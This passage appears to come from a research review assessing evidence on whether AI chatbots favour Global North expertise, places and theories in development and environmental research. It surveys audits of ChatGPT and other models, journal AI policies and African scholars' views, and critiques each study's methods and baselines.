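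The two researchers acknowledge that they haven't tested whether the scores are accurate, because they couldn't find an expert who knew the economy well enough and would score even 50 articles. Robin Nunkoo, who chaired the committee that devised the national research strategy, helped to write the criteria and judge whether the results looked plausible. Earlier work had found that ChatGPT scores papers better from the abstract than from the full text, which suggests to the researchers that it guesses a score rather than evaluating the research. ChatGPT 4o-mini is also a small model from 2024, and current models may be much better at reading papers.

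The study weakens the idea that a model can apply only the standards that dominate its training text, since new instructions alone overturned the ranking. But a funder that kept the British criteria and only added a reference to the local context would get almost the same winners as before.

But the study can't show whether ChatGPT marks research down for coming from the global South, because every article had an author in Mauritius. To test this, researchers could vary only the country or the author's university in an abstract and see whether the score changes.

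Ranking research by national value could also create a hierarchy of its own. Articles in theoretical chemistry, computational work and the classification of species lost the most from this ranking. If Mauritius rewarded only research that scored well, its scholars would have reason to stick to local applications and leave theory to richer countries. Nunkoo and Thelwall recognise part of this problem. They suggest using the quality and value scores together, because a country may later need the expertise behind a paper of no immediate use.

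### What the journals allow

In *A note on papers submitted to the journal*, the editors of the European Journal of Development Research say they don't currently endorse the use of generative AI in submissions, though they don't mention colonialism. Authors who use it must use it sparingly, justify it, and declare it in both the acknowledgements and the methods section. Overuse disqualifies the paper.

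The editors give two main reasons. Early-career researchers learn to publish by drafting text and analysing data, and they can't learn this if they hand the work to a machine. The editors also worry that papers written with AI will have an unfair advantage over those written without it. Both reasons would still apply to a perfectly balanced model, because neither depends on where the training text comes from. The first is a version of the displacement charge, in which people lose an apprenticeship rather than a job. To support it with evidence, researchers would have to follow beginners for several years and compare what they can do unaided.

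Other journals are more permissive. The Philippine Journal of Development's *Use of Artificial Intelligence* policy lets authors use AI if they disclose anything beyond basic spelling and grammar checks. In Pakistan, the Journal of Development and Social Sciences' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) allows it as an aid to scholarly work. A journal policy from the Polytechnic University of the Philippines, *Use of Generative AI and AI-Assisted Technologies Policies*, allows up to 15 percent of a manuscript to be AI-generated, but editors have no dependable way of measuring the percentage. Three policies are too few to show that journals in the Global South are generally more permissive.

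*Development in Practice* also accepts papers written with AI, provided the authors acknowledge it. Its call for a special issue, *Artificial Intelligence and Development Practice in the Global South*, lists dangers including racism in AI-generated answers, job losses and data centres' water use. It also mentions benefits, such as help with languages and helping activists quickly find obscure documents they could use to hold aid institutions to account. Authors who use AI for analysis should consider what that use implies for their own research.

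The journal's practice is therefore milder than the roundtable's language. Its editors could reasonably defend the difference, since a ban wouldn't change who owns the technology and would most hurt authors who need help with English. Disclosure doesn't address their main complaint either, because a reader who learns that a chatbot helped frame the argument still can't tell which other framings it left out.

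### African scholars on the same tools

Jacob Jaygbay used to edit for CODESRIA, a pan-African social science council based in Dakar, and now works for Microsoft. In a paper published in the council's bulletin in March 2026, he accepts much of what the objectors say about training data. He argues that because African research is scarce in that data, models may overshadow Indigenous knowledge and carry a Western view into policy decisions. But he wants Africans to change the models by training them on African research, oral traditions and reports that never reach academic databases.

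Jaygbay also expects African researchers to benefit considerably from machine translation between Arabic, English, French and Portuguese, because it would cost less than hiring translators and let scholars in Dakar, Maputo and Cairo read one another's work sooner. He gives no prices or error rates, though, and his employer sells the technology he recommends. His proposals also conflict. He warns that African researchers lack protection for their intellectual property, and notes that the African Union's convention on cybersecurity and personal data doesn't cover it. Supplying more African texts for training would make a model more representative, but it would also give companies more of the material he wants to protect.

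Dickson Okello, a Kenyan scholar who works with smallholder farmers and herders, gives a more personal account in *African Scholarship Research-Based Writing in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an essay on the Social Science Research Council's site about African peacebuilding. He uses AI to sharpen research questions, summarise literature and find weak points in his arguments, but not to generate data or do his theoretical reasoning. He checks every source it suggests because, in his experience, it can invent plausible references.

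Okello shares the worry that African scholars who adopt AI-generated frameworks uncritically will repeat Western accounts of conflict and development. Yet he thinks AI can "level the playing field". Many young African researchers teach long hours and get little mentoring or editorial help, and a chatbot can show them how to structure a dissertation. The editors of the *European Journal of Development Research* fear that AI will instead widen inequalities, and both could be right. A doctoral student in Nairobi with a good chatbot may catch up with a student in Manchester who has an attentive supervisor, while overtaking a classmate who can't afford the subscription.

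The disagreement about training is similar. Having a chatbot write drafts may replace useful lessons for a student with a good supervisor, but it may be the only feedback available to a student whose supervisor never comments on drafts. The journal's guidelines partly allow for this by including the question of whether a lack of resources made AI necessary, but their example is about data collection and analysis, not learning to write.

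Jaygbay and Okello each have their own reasons for liking the tools. *Reframing the Debate* (2026), a later essay on Kujenga Amani, the site that published Okello's, also encourages African social scientists to use generative AI ethically in every phase of research. It would take a survey to find out how common either view is among African scholars.

### The case for cheaper English

Academic publishing was excluding people long before 2022, but the objectors compare chatbots with a fair system. The main citation databases favour English-language work from the North. A researcher with a strong study and weak English can pay an editor, ask a colleague for a favour or risk rejection for the prose. Okello argues that African scholars are sometimes held back by their language and not their ideas. If a chatbot can fix the language for little or no money, refusing it protects the advantage of people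 who grew up speaking English or can pay for help.

Translation strengthens this reply. Wu asks in the abstract what AI means for scholars working in non-Western languages. A scholar could write in Arabic or Swahili and let readers elsewhere translate the work, which would make English less dominant. This depends on the quality of translation, which is likely to be worst for languages with the least digital text.

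Van Rooy argues in *The Need for an Authentic African Voice in a Scholarly Sea* that AI writing assistance appears to help but will prevent such a voice from developing. Okello thinks AI can polish prose without changing its intellectual substance, as long as people use it properly. Researchers could test this disagreement by asking authors to compare their drafts with the edited versions and mark where the meaning has shifted. Even if each edit is harmless, more African scholars might get published while sounding less distinct from everyone else, so AI could both widen access and make scholarly writing more uniform. Evidence on who gains from AI writing help and how it affects the variety of published work would help assess both claims.

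The objection about ownership remains even if chatbots make it cheaper to write in English. Ekuma, a development scholar at the University of Manchester, rejects both prohibition and uncritical use, but he warns that a few corporations and countries control the computing power, data and expertise. Institutions that depend on them may be unable to scrutinise what they buy. Even if a chatbot wrote perfect English for every scholar in Africa, the company that owned it could still raise the price or withdraw the model.

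*From imagining a just world to making it possible* (Dowd and Garikipati, 2026) summarises the closing lecture of the Dublin conference, in which the geographer Mark Graham made a related argument about the hidden labour and extractive supply chains behind AI. This argument gives "colonial" a material meaning as well as an intellectual one, and assessing it requires different evidence, such as contracts, prices and wages. Graham suggested that some of this evidence could be collected through Fairwork, a project that assesses companies against standards for fair working conditions.

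## Whose expertise and which places chatbots favour

Researchers can check part of the charge that chatbots favour the Global North by counting what chatbots write. Two teams have done so on a large scale. One asked ChatGPT about restoring damaged ecosystems and counted the experts, countries and organisations it named. The other, which included Mark Graham, the geographer who gave the closing lecture in Dublin, made ChatGPT choose between two places more than 20 million times. Both found a strong lean towards rich countries, but neither measured how much of it was already in the texts ChatGPT was trained on.

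### ChatGPT on ecological restoration

Ecological restoration means helping a damaged ecosystem, such as a cleared forest or a drained wetland, to recover. For an audit published in 2024, Danilo Urzedo and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, wrote 30 questions about restoration and put each one to ChatGPT 1,000 times. According to CSIRO's *Study finds that AI chatbots neglect diverse sources of conservation expertise*, the questions covered knowledge, such as who the experts are; the organisations that take part in restoration; and the techniques people use and how well they work. The team then judged the 30,000 answers against debates about justice in conservation, which concern whose knowledge counts and who gets a say.

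More than two thirds of ChatGPT's answers relied on male academics at US universities. The answers covered 145 countries, but only 7 percent of the evidence came from low- and lower-middle-income countries, where roughly half of the world's people live. Indigenous and community projects supplied 2 percent. ChatGPT named 265 organisations, more than half of them non-profits, and the World Wide Fund for Nature accounted for 9.8 percent of the mentions. Trees made up almost 92 percent of the plants ChatGPT mentioned, although planting trees in grassland or savannah can degrade the soil and use up scarce water.

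"Relied on" and "evidence" are loose terms here, because ChatGPT didn't consult any experts and the team only counted the names it produced. The count misses a technique from Kenya if the answer doesn't mention Kenya. The 7 percent is therefore a better measure of who gets credit than of where the advice came from.

Asking each of the 30 questions 1,000 times shows very precisely how ChatGPT answers them, but not how it would answer a different question, such as how to restore dry woodland in Malawi, which might bring up other names.

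In a follow-up, members of the team put 20 questions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, again 1,000 times each, collecting 40,000 answers between June and August 2023. They also asked for the main experts in the field and looked up the first 100 different names from each version. GPT-4 was more accurate, in that more of the experts it named were real people. The share of experts based in the United States fell from 73 percent with GPT-3.5 to 57 percent with GPT-4, and GPT-4 named 33 countries that GPT-3.5 had left out.

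But the new countries got few mentions. The most frequently named 8 percent of countries accounted for 72.2 percent of all mentions in GPT-3.5's answers and 75.5 percent in GPT-4's, so GPT-4's mentions were slightly more concentrated. Low-income countries got 2 percent. The team reports in its summary that 88 percent of GPT-4's evidence came from high-income countries, but in the detailed results that figure includes upper-middle-income countries, such as Brazil and China.

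Male academics made up 46 percent of the experts GPT-4 named, well below the two thirds in the first audit. Part of the gap may be due to the follow-up counting each expert once, whereas the first audit counted answers, which would have given more weight to a few famous Americans whom ChatGPT named repeatedly. The first method is closer to what users see, because someone who asks ChatGPT a single question is likely to get those famous names.

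These audits mainly count who and what the chatbot mentions. Pape and Woodrich (2026), in *Examining preference in chatbot answers related to ecological restoration prescriptions*, use qualitative methods to study which treatments chatbots favour. Judging these preferences requires a different standard from judging a list of experts, because the right treatment depends on the ecosystem. Planting trees may be right for a cleared rainforest but wrong for a savannah, regardless of how many countries the answer mentions.

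### Twenty million comparisons of places

*The silicon gaze*, a January 2026 paper by Kerche, Zook and Graham, examines how ChatGPT ranks places. The title adapts "the male gaze", a film theory term for showing women as objects of men's desire. Between March and May 2025, the team sent 20.3 million questions to GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model. A typical question was "Which country is safer, Germany or Brazil?" The team used 311 such comparisons, on topics from safety and political stability to pizza, laziness and smell. They compared 197 countries, along with US and Brazilian states, US and British cities, and neighbourhoods in London, New York and Rio de Janeiro.

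When the team used ChatGPT's ordinary website to ask for the best country in the world, it replied with a long list of criteria and candidate countries, all rich and most Western. To get a single winner, the team added an instruction to answer with only one name, ending "You have to pick one."

The model sometimes favoured whichever place came first in the question, so the team asked about every pair in both orders. For 197 countries, this takes 197 × 196 = 38,612 questions per comparison. A country gained a point if the model chose it both times and lost a point if the model chose the other country both times. If the two answers conflicted, neither country's score changed. The team ranked countries by their total scores, which could range from −196 to 196.

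About 16 percent of the country comparisons ended in a tie or a refusal. Ties and refusals were most common for insulting questions about people, such as who is stupid or ugly, and least common for questions about safety, corruption and political stability. The team suspects that tuning on human ratings taught the model to avoid insulting individuals but not to avoid judging societies.

When the model ranked countries by where people are smarter, it put every high-income country in the top group. Tunisia and South Africa were the only African countries above the middle, and Chad came last. Within Brazil, the model ranked São Paulo far above Amazonas and Maranhão, which are in regions where most people are Black, Indigenous or of mixed descent. In the three big cities, it tended to place beautiful people in white or affluent neighbourhoods. Other rankings followed income less closely. Iran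 came first for poetry, and Nigeria did well for music.

The scores show which countries the model favours but not how strongly. The team set the model's temperature to 0.1. Temperature controls how often a model picks a less likely word, and lowering it from 1 to 0.1 raises the odds between two answers to the tenth power. A model that would have picked Germany over Brazil 60 percent of the time then picks it about 98 percent of the time, and Germany usually gets the full point. Chad could therefore finish last whether the model leans against it slightly or overwhelmingly in most pairings.

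The low temperature probably also helps explain why the model gave the same answer 97 percent of the time when the team repeated a question. But its choices were sometimes inconsistent with one another, so it could choose A over B and B over C, but C over A. The rankings therefore summarise thousands of separate choices and don't reveal a fixed order inside the model.

### Five explanations for the rankings

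Kerche, Zook and Graham sort the biases they see into five overlapping types:

- Availability bias: the model favours places with plenty of text that developers can easily collect, most of it in English. France came first for bread, while sub-Saharan Africa did badly despite its own baking traditions.
- Pattern bias: the model repeats words that often occur together. If people online often write about "smart Finns", Finland does well, whatever its schools are like.
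- Averaging bias: the model blends many descriptions into one popular story. The team attributes Iran's first place for poetry to the worldwide fame of poets such as Rumi and Hafez.
- Trope bias: the model recycles stereotypes that are too mild for its safety tuning to block. Costa Rica came first for "vibes", probably because travel writers so often quote its slogan "pura vida".
- Proxy bias: the model substitutes something that people can count for something they can't. The United States and Israel did well for "entrepreneurial spirit", which the team links to figures on start-ups and venture capital. Street traders don't appear in those figures.

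The team developed these types by reading the rankings and describes them as its own interpretation. It didn't compare the rankings with national income, the amount of text about each country or any other measure, so it hasn't shown that any of the five types produced a particular result. The same explanation can also fit opposite results. A shortage of text is supposed to explain why African countries rank low for bread, but also why Iran ranks high for poetry, because one famous theme dominates the little text there is. A shortage of text therefore doesn't predict whether a country will rank high or low. A simple test would be to count web pages about each country's bread and see whether the count predicts its rank.

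The types are more useful as questions for readers. The team suggests asking who is missing from any chatbot answer about a place, which measurable stand-ins the answer uses, and whether it reads like a cliché.

A much smaller study, *ChatGPT Exhibits Bias Toward Developed Countries Over Developing Ones* (Georgiou, 2025), let ChatGPT write freely and compared its descriptions of the ten countries with the highest Human Development Index and the ten with the lowest. The index is a United Nations measure that combines life expectancy, schooling and income. Software that scored the wording found the descriptions generally positive for all the countries, but more so for the richer ones.

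That may reflect either prejudice or accuracy. A truthful account of a country after a civil war needs words such as "hunger" and "displacement", which lower the score. Scoring encyclopaedia entries on the same 20 countries would help to separate the two explanations. If the gap between rich and poor countries were just as wide in those entries, ChatGPT would not have added to it.

### Mirroring a bias and amplifying it

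The same problem affects the two large audits. The University of Oxford's press release about the 20 million comparisons is headlined *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities*, but its first paragraph uses "mirroring", which is a different claim. A model mirrors a bias if its answers are as skewed as the texts it learned from, and amplifies it if they are more skewed.

Suppose that 7 percent of a chatbot's restoration examples come from poorer countries, as in the first CSIRO audit. The significance of that figure depends on how much of the literature comes from those countries. The literature shares below are invented.

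| Poorer countries' share of the literature | Their share of the chatbot's examples | What the chatbot does |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7% | Amplifies the skew |
| 7% | 7% | Mirrors it |
| 4% | 7% | Reduces it |

The 7 percent figure is consistent with all three rows because Urzedo and his colleagues measured the chatbot's share but not the literature's. In the follow-up, they recommend counting the real experts in each region for comparison.

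The figures for ecology as a whole are partial. SEFARI's *Women and 'Global South' missing from list of top-publishing ecologists* describes a study of the 1,051 authors who published most in 13 leading journals of ecology and conservation. Only 11 percent were women, and the Global South was "strikingly under-represented". CNRS's *Ecology* reports that the geographic diversity of authors has increased by 15 percent since 1980, but that men and Western countries are still over-represented. A chatbot that copied this literature faithfully would name mostly men from rich countries.

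On gender, GPT-4 may have done slightly better than the journals. More than 60 percent of the experts it named worked at universities, and 46 percent of all the experts were male academics. Men therefore made up at most 77 percent of the academics it named, compared with 89 percent of the journals' most prolific authors. The comparison is rough because restoration is only one part of ecology and the team may not have been able to classify every name. Still, it shows that comparing a chatbot's figures with the literature can change how damning they look.

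A chatbot can amplify a skew in its training text without any other source of bias. If 60 percent of the texts on a technique describe American projects and 40 percent describe Indian ones, a chatbot that always gives the single most likely example will give an American one every time. Asking for ten examples could elicit some Indian projects too. The amount of amplification therefore depends partly on the question, and a request for "the main experts" is likely to amplify the skew a lot.

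A chatbot that mirrors the literature exactly can still do harm, because it serves people in developing countries badly. Most of the official pledges to restore land under international agreements come from these countries, Urzedo notes, and people there need evidence about their own soils and species. Graham adds that AI can broadcast biases "at scale", which is amplification in another sense. Even if the chatbot's answers are no more skewed than the journals, millions of people may read them and then cite or hire the same experts, which an audit of the answers can't detect.

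### Tests that include a baseline

Some researchers have designed tests that compare a model's selections with the pool it chose from, although mostly using papers on computing or AI. In *Who Gets Cited?* (2025), Jiangen He asked four models to choose references from pools of papers with invented author names, so each pool's gender mix was known. The models favoured male names, and also whichever gender was in the majority. The second result is amplification in the strict sense, because the majority's share of the selected references was larger than its share of the pool. Bias was smallest in the social sciences.

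For *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) hid citations in 1,746 papers from leading conferences on language technology and had six models write replacements. The models chose popular and older papers more often than the human authors had. But people often cite scholars from their own social circle, and the models chose work from further outside it. This could help good researchers with few connections, provided their papers are already well known.

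Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Recommended?*, found that chatbots did not amplify nationality bias when recommending scholars. They asked GPT-4o, Claude and the Chinese model GLM for the 50 most important scholars in each of four branches of AI and compared the answers with lists that people had compiled. The models didn't overrepresent men, white scholars or scholars from rich countries. However, the human lists relied partly on citation counts, so they already favoured famous scholars. When the models were asked to recommend papers, only 15 percent of GPT-4o's suggestions and 20 percent of Claude's were correct.

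*Location Not Found* (2026) reports a clearer gap, from a test of 32 models on questions whose answers vary by place. American answers made up 26 percent of the test's data but 50 percent of what the models gave. The gap ranged from almost nothing for Falcon 3 to 42 percentage points for Grok 4. However, the baseline is a set of test answers, and American material may well make up an even larger share of the web than of the models' output, so the models could be reflecting the web even though they misrepresent the world.

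There is good evidence that models amplify fame, at least in the fields researchers have tested. The evidence on nationality is mixed and depends on the baseline. None of these tests covers development research, where the mix of authors and countries is quite different from AI's.

### Forced choices and older models

OpenAI rejected the conclusions of the 20-million-question audit. In Axios' *Study finds ChatGPT reflects stereotypes of U.S. cities and countries* (2026), a spokesperson said that research that forces a model to choose and uses older models does not show how people typically use ChatGPT or how current models behave.

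The objection about forced choices is partly right. Few people ask a chatbot which of two countries has smellier people, and even fewer tell it not to explain its answer. The team acknowledges that its design suppresses nuance, but defends it as a way to expose associations that polite answers hide. These associations could matter when a company uses a model to sort job applicants or choose investment sites, since such software may also require a single answer. The audit didn't test any of these uses.

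Models also lean towards rich places when they are not forced to choose between two names. In *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024) asked models to rate locations from 0 to 10 on qualities such as attractiveness, and the models gave higher ratings to locations with higher incomes. The free descriptions in Georgiou's study also lean towards rich places.

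The objection about the model's age is stronger. GPT-4o-mini came out in 2024, and OpenAI has since replaced it. The team compared its answers with those of the larger GPT-4o and found only a 3 percent difference, but they did this for only one question, about which places are more LGBTQ+ friendly. That isn't enough to show that all 311 comparisons would give the same results on a larger model, let alone a later one.

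Regional bias also varies between models. *Regional Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports on ten models that answered 100 neutral forced-choice prompts. Bias scores ranged from 9.5 for GPT-3.5 to 2.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The most biased models kept naming a region even when the prompt stated that the options were equivalent. These results count against the claim by Kerche and colleagues that bias is an inherent feature of LLMs, at least if "inherent" means that developers can do little about it. But a model can get a low score by declining to choose, and the stories it writes may still reflect regional associations.

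*Insidious by Design* (2026) describes a test in which two South African academics asked ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot to continue stories about characters with different names. They ran it between September 2025 and February 2026. A character called Nompilo Tshuma woke up in a poor area and hoped for something better. One called Schalk, an Afrikaner name, had a bursary and an engineering society to join. The academics found similar patterns in all four chatbots, so newer products haven't escaped the problem. The test was small, with 12 names, two opening lines and about one story for each combination, and they call their findings suggestive. It also had no baseline, so the chatbots may have been copying real differences in wealth in South Africa, which is very unequal. But a writer who gave every Black character a poor home would still be stereotyping.

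### Whether searching the web helps

A chatbot with a search tool could find local sources that its training missed. Francisco Kerche, lead author on the 20-million-question audit, has since tested this with Hafner and other colleagues in *Web search in Latin America* (2026). They wrote questions about 1,901 news events in nine Latin American countries, all from April and May 2025, after the models' training had ended. They put these questions to three search engines and four models with web search, varying the language and the user's location. The search engines provide a baseline that the earlier audit lacked.

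When the user was in the country and wrote in its main language, an average of 41.3 percent of the news outlets that the search engines returned were domestic. The domestic share was lower for all four models, by 3.6 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and 11.6 for Perplexity's model. The models therefore amplified foreign outlets relative to ordinary search, although GPT-4o-mini's result didn't differ significantly from Google's alone.

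The team also measured how often the same outlets came up. It calculated the chance that an outlet picked at random from one answer matches one picked at random from another, and took the inverse. If the chance is 1 in 100, the system behaves as if it drew evenly on 100 outlets. For questions in English about a single country, every model drew on fewer outlets than the search engines did. Results in the local languages were mixed, with Grok drawing on more outlets than the search engines.

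One reason for caution is that the team counted every page three of the models retrieved, but could count only the pages GPT-4o-mini cited in its answers. More domestic news isn't always better, especially where a government controls the press, and the team wants a balance of local and foreign sources. The paper is from November 2026, but its models are from 2024 and early 2025, including the same GPT-4o-mini as the earlier audit. News also differs from research, where the relevant local source may be a thesis or a ministry report that no search engine lists.

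Finding better sources may not be enough. Kerche and colleagues cite a test by Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues in which adding Google search made Gemini slightly more accurate about different cultures but also more likely to choose stereotypical answers. For countries with few websites, a better search tool would also still find little local material. Among the nine countries, the average domestic share generally rose with the number of websites registered under a country's own domain, and only Brazil and Argentina had an average above half on every system.

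## How chatbots explain environmental damage and poverty

Counting the names in chatbot answers shows only who gets credit. One theory could crowd out others in how the answers explain a problem, whom they hold responsible and what they recommend. The evidence on this comes from a much-cited study of environmental problems and several smaller studies of development advice.

### Nine environmental problems

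Hamish van der Ven, who studies sustainable business at the University of British Columbia, ran the environmental study with his students and published it in *Environmental Research Letters*. They wrote 14 prompts about what a problem is, the evidence for it, its causes, its consequences and possible solutions. According to Anthropocene's *How AI narrows our vision of climate solutions* (2025), three researchers separately put the prompts to four chatbots for each of nine problems, including climate change, deforestation, soil erosion and declining fisheries, and collected 1,512 answers in total. The team used ChatGPT and GPT-4 from OpenAI, and Claude Instant and Claude 2 from Anthropic, so that they could compare two companies and two generations of chatbots.

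The team drew up a list of biases from earlier research and labelled the answers wherever they showed one. It also counted words. To study blame, for example, it counted how often each kind of actor came up in the answers to three prompts (who causes the problem, who is most responsible, and a request to name names).

The chatbots mostly proposed modest remedies, such as sustainable technology, public awareness and education, and were far less likely to propose changes that would disrupt the economic or political order. In UBC Magazine's *Is artificial intelligence bad for the environment?*, van der Ven writes that the chatbots avoided "dismantling colonialism or rethinking infinite economic growth" as solutions, and that almost none of their answers used the term "environmental justice". They blamed governments far more than businesses and mostly overlooked investors. They often mentioned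 the vulnerability of Indigenous peoples but rarely that of women or Black people. Most of their information came from scientists in industrialised countries, and little came from local or Indigenous knowledge. The newer chatbots were as biased as the older ones.

The word counts are easy to repeat but crude, because an answer can explain that people in poor neighbourhoods breathe the dirtiest air without using the term "environmental justice". The question "Who is most responsible?" is also ambiguous, because it can mean who caused the damage or whose job it is to stop it. A chatbot that names governments because it reads the question the second way isn't necessarily excusing oil companies.

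"Incremental" can also mean either that a change is small or that it leaves the economic system alone. In an informal later test, Earth Hero's *Are AI Chatbots Biased on Climate?*, every chatbot recommended measures such as renewable energy, efficiency and electric transport. The article faults them for not addressing the near-halving of emissions needed by 2030. But replacing the world's coal and gas plants would be a huge physical change, even if the same companies owned the new plants and economies kept growing. Van der Ven criticizes the chatbots partly for proposing too little and partly for leaving the economic system alone, and someone could accept the first criticism but reject the second.

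Other researchers have since generalized the result beyond what the study covered. *A reflexive artificial intelligence governance for transformative change in sustainability* cites the study to support the claim that "AI systems, like chatbots" favour incremental solutions and avoid systemic change, but the study covered only four chatbots, all available by mid-2023.

### Newer models and the German public

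A study of 31 more recent models gives a different impression. Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026), in *Greener Than Humans?*, gave the models 17 statements from a survey that the German government has run every two years since 1996. Seven measure emotional concern about the environment, and ten measure how people think about it. Nineteen models scored higher on both scales than the average German in 2024, and only four scored lower on both. The team found no systematic link between a model's scores and its size or country of origin.

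The statements include some ideas that van der Ven's chatbots left out, such as that the industrialised world has reached natural limits to growth and that people must find ways to live well without growth. The combined scores don't show how the models answered these two statements. Even if the models agreed with both, the two studies could be consistent, because a model may endorse an idea when someone presents it but not raise it in reply to an open question. The answers van der Ven collected are closer to what a student would see.

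When asked what emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide should cost, most models gave figures well below 300 euros, the German Environment Agency's estimate of the damage. Eleven gave about 100 euros or less, close to the average European permit price of 73 euros in 2025. Kunkel and colleagues warn against reading much into the prices, because models handle large numbers poorly and small changes in wording can shift some answers greatly. Still, green attitudes combined with a carbon price near the current one would fit van der Ven's description fairly well.

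### Advice on development and aid

Sioux McKenna and Nompilo Tshuma, who tested chatbots with South African names in *Insidious by Design*, also asked the same four chatbots directly about development. Their four questions were how the "developed" and "underdeveloped" worlds differ, how African countries can achieve development, what developing countries need, and how aid organisations should work in Africa.

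All four chatbots began the first answer by warning that such labels oversimplify, but then used them. Copilot produced a table contrasting "strong" economies with "weak" ones. Each chatbot listed much the same needs for developing countries, including good governance, infrastructure, education and a more diverse economy. On aid, all four recommended local ownership, stronger local skills and "decolonisation".

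No chatbot explained underdevelopment as the direct result of colonial extraction, as the historian Walter Rodney did in 1972. None mentioned the Egyptian economist Samir Amin, a leading dependency theorist. One of the 16 answers mentioned Dambisa Moyo's *Dead Aid*, which argues that aid has harmed Africa. McKenna and Tshuma reasonably treat the book's near-absence as part of the neglect of African critics. But Moyo wants trade, foreign investment and borrowing on the bond markets to replace aid, so the near-absence of her book isn't evidence of a market-led slant.

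Sixteen answers are too few to show how often a chatbot would mention Rodney. The wording also matters, because "What do developing countries need?" prompts a list of missing things rather than an explanation of why they are missing. A better test of theory would be to ask chatbots many times why a country is poor. But the four chatbots agreed closely, so the pattern is less likely to be due to one unusual model or answer.

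### Plans for coal and peat regions

Michel and Ecker (2025), in *Seeing economic development like a large language model*, looked more closely at how a chatbot uses theories that are evidently in its training data. They recorded 55 conversations with ChatGPT-4o. Thirty were about places that are giving up coal or peat (Asturias in Spain, Lusatia in Germany and the Irish Midlands), fifteen were about Madrid, Berlin and Dublin, and ten were about economic geography as a discipline.

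The EU's Just Transition Mechanism gives money to regions that depend on fossil fuels. In each regional conversation, the researchers asked ChatGPT to describe the region's economic geography, analyse how the mechanism supports the region, and critically assess the policy using concepts and authors from that field.

The descriptions of the three regions were much alike, with sections on farming and mining, industry, and services, followed by balanced "challenges and opportunities". They mentioned unemployment and shrinking populations but hardly ever who had made the decisions that led to them. They described "the region" as investing and diversifying, as if it were a person. None of them explained why the region was moving away from coal or peat, or discussed how class, gender or ethnicity affects who loses out.

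When asked what economic geography is, ChatGPT named David Harvey, a Marxist, and Doreen Massey, another critic of uneven development, in all ten conversations. When asked to assess the policy, it mentioned each in a little over a third of the 30 conversations. It used "path dependence", the idea that past choices limit present ones, in all 30, and "regional innovation systems" or "learning regions" in 23. ChatGPT could list radical theories but often didn't apply them to a practical problem.

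The chatbot could also cite a radical scholar without conveying his argument. Harvey's "spatial fix" refers to how capitalism postpones its crises by moving surplus capital to new places. One answer about Lusatia used the phrase to mean that EU money would "fix the spatial imbalances" between regions. A researcher who only counted the names cited would record that answer as including a Marxist view.

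Michel and Ecker point out that asking ChatGPT to "describe" and "analyse" rather than "explain" probably shaped the answers. They compared its answers about the regions with its answers about capital cities, but did not compare either with texts written by people. The EU's own planning documents may well read the same way. If so, ChatGPT has learned the genre its users would expect.

### Questions from women farmers in India

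Practical advice can be useless if it leaves out a cause of the problem. Researchers at CGIAR, a network of agricultural research centres, tested this by asking five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, questions that a woman farming in India might ask. The first version of their report, *Assessment of how well Large Language Models (LLMs) answer questions* (2025), lists 15 questions, including "Are men better farmers than women?" and whether women can have the same access as men to inputs such as seed and fertiliser. The researchers told the models to keep their answers short and simple enough for WhatsApp.

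All five models supported equality and encouraged women to farm and start businesses. They all said women can have the same access to inputs as men, but only three acknowledged any obstacles. In a later version of *How accurately do the large language models (LLMs) powering chatbots respond*, Magalhaes, Singaraju and Koo point out that women make up barely 14 percent of landowners in rural landowning households in India. When asked for labour-saving technologies, three models mainly suggested hand weeders and basic seed planters, not motorised tools.

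The instruction to be brief may explain some of the omissions. A farmer without credit may also find a hand weeder more useful than a power weeder she can't buy. The word "can" is ambiguous too, since a woman may have a legal right that her family or village won't let her use. The researchers wrote the questions and judged the answers themselves. They didn't ask farmers which answers helped, and they didn't test follow-up questions. Even so, a farmer who learns about her right to a loan but not about the land title a bank may demand gets an optimistic account of why women farmers are poor.

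CGIAR's evaluation staff later wrote on their blog that the test had exposed "troubling gaps", including stereotypes and missed inequalities. They left out that every model had supported women's equality, so readers would think the results were worse than they were.

### From a slanted answer to an unfair advantage

Critics argue, roughly, that chatbot answers favour a particular theory that scholars contest, such as the view that poor places mainly need better governance, skills and technology. They say the theory gains ground unfairly because users take the answers as neutral.

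The studies above support the first claim fairly well, at least for open questions to the models they tested, and the second is clearly true of development studies. But the conclusion doesn't follow from the three claims alone. A contested theory can still be the best one available, and then advancing it isn't unfair. Users may also take an answer as neutral without changing their minds.

### When the mainstream view is right

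Chatbots also follow mainstream views on the causes of climate change, and few researchers object. *In the end, the story of climate change was one of hope*, a study of stories that ChatGPT wrote about global warming, found that they closely resembled what politicians, international organisations and leading media say. None of the stories conveyed climate denial, which a chatbot would have to include if it gave every contested view equal space.

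Evidence can settle what causes warming, but whether rich countries should stop growing their economies also depends on what people value. Explanations of poverty mix questions of evidence, such as whether colonial rule lowered a country's income, with questions of value, such as whether income is the right measure of a good society. Leaving out a rival theory is a more serious fault when a chatbot answers a question of value, because mainstream views have no greater authority there.

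Van der Ven told Anthropocene he was surprised how often chatbots recommended public awareness and education despite "overwhelming evidence" that awareness doesn't work. If he is right, the chatbots gave bad advice by ordinary scientific standards, and readers can accept this criticism without sharing his politics.

Economists have tried to test the slant against published findings. In *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) selected 878 results from a collection of cause-and-effect findings in leading economics and finance journals. Supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect different answers on each, and the published result agreed with one side. For example, supporters of intervention might expect a higher minimum wage to sustain employment, while supporters of free markets might expect it to reduce hiring.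 The researchers then had twenty models predict each result.

On average, the models were right 70.3 percent of the time when the result favoured the interventionists and 59.8 percent when it favoured the free-marketeers. Of the 20 models, 17 were more accurate when the result favoured the interventionists. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models are less reliable in one ideological direction than the other.

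The models were right more often about interventionist results than free-market ones, but ideology may explain less of this gap than the paper's title suggests. The published results favoured the interventionists 57.7 percent of the time. A model that knew 30 percent of the answers and guessed the rest in that same proportion would get 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.577, or 70 percent, of the interventionist results right and 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.423, or 60 percent, of the free-market ones. Those figures almost exactly match the observed averages, so a model that merely follows the literature could produce the gap. This calculation is simplified, because models could also answer that an effect was mixed or absent.

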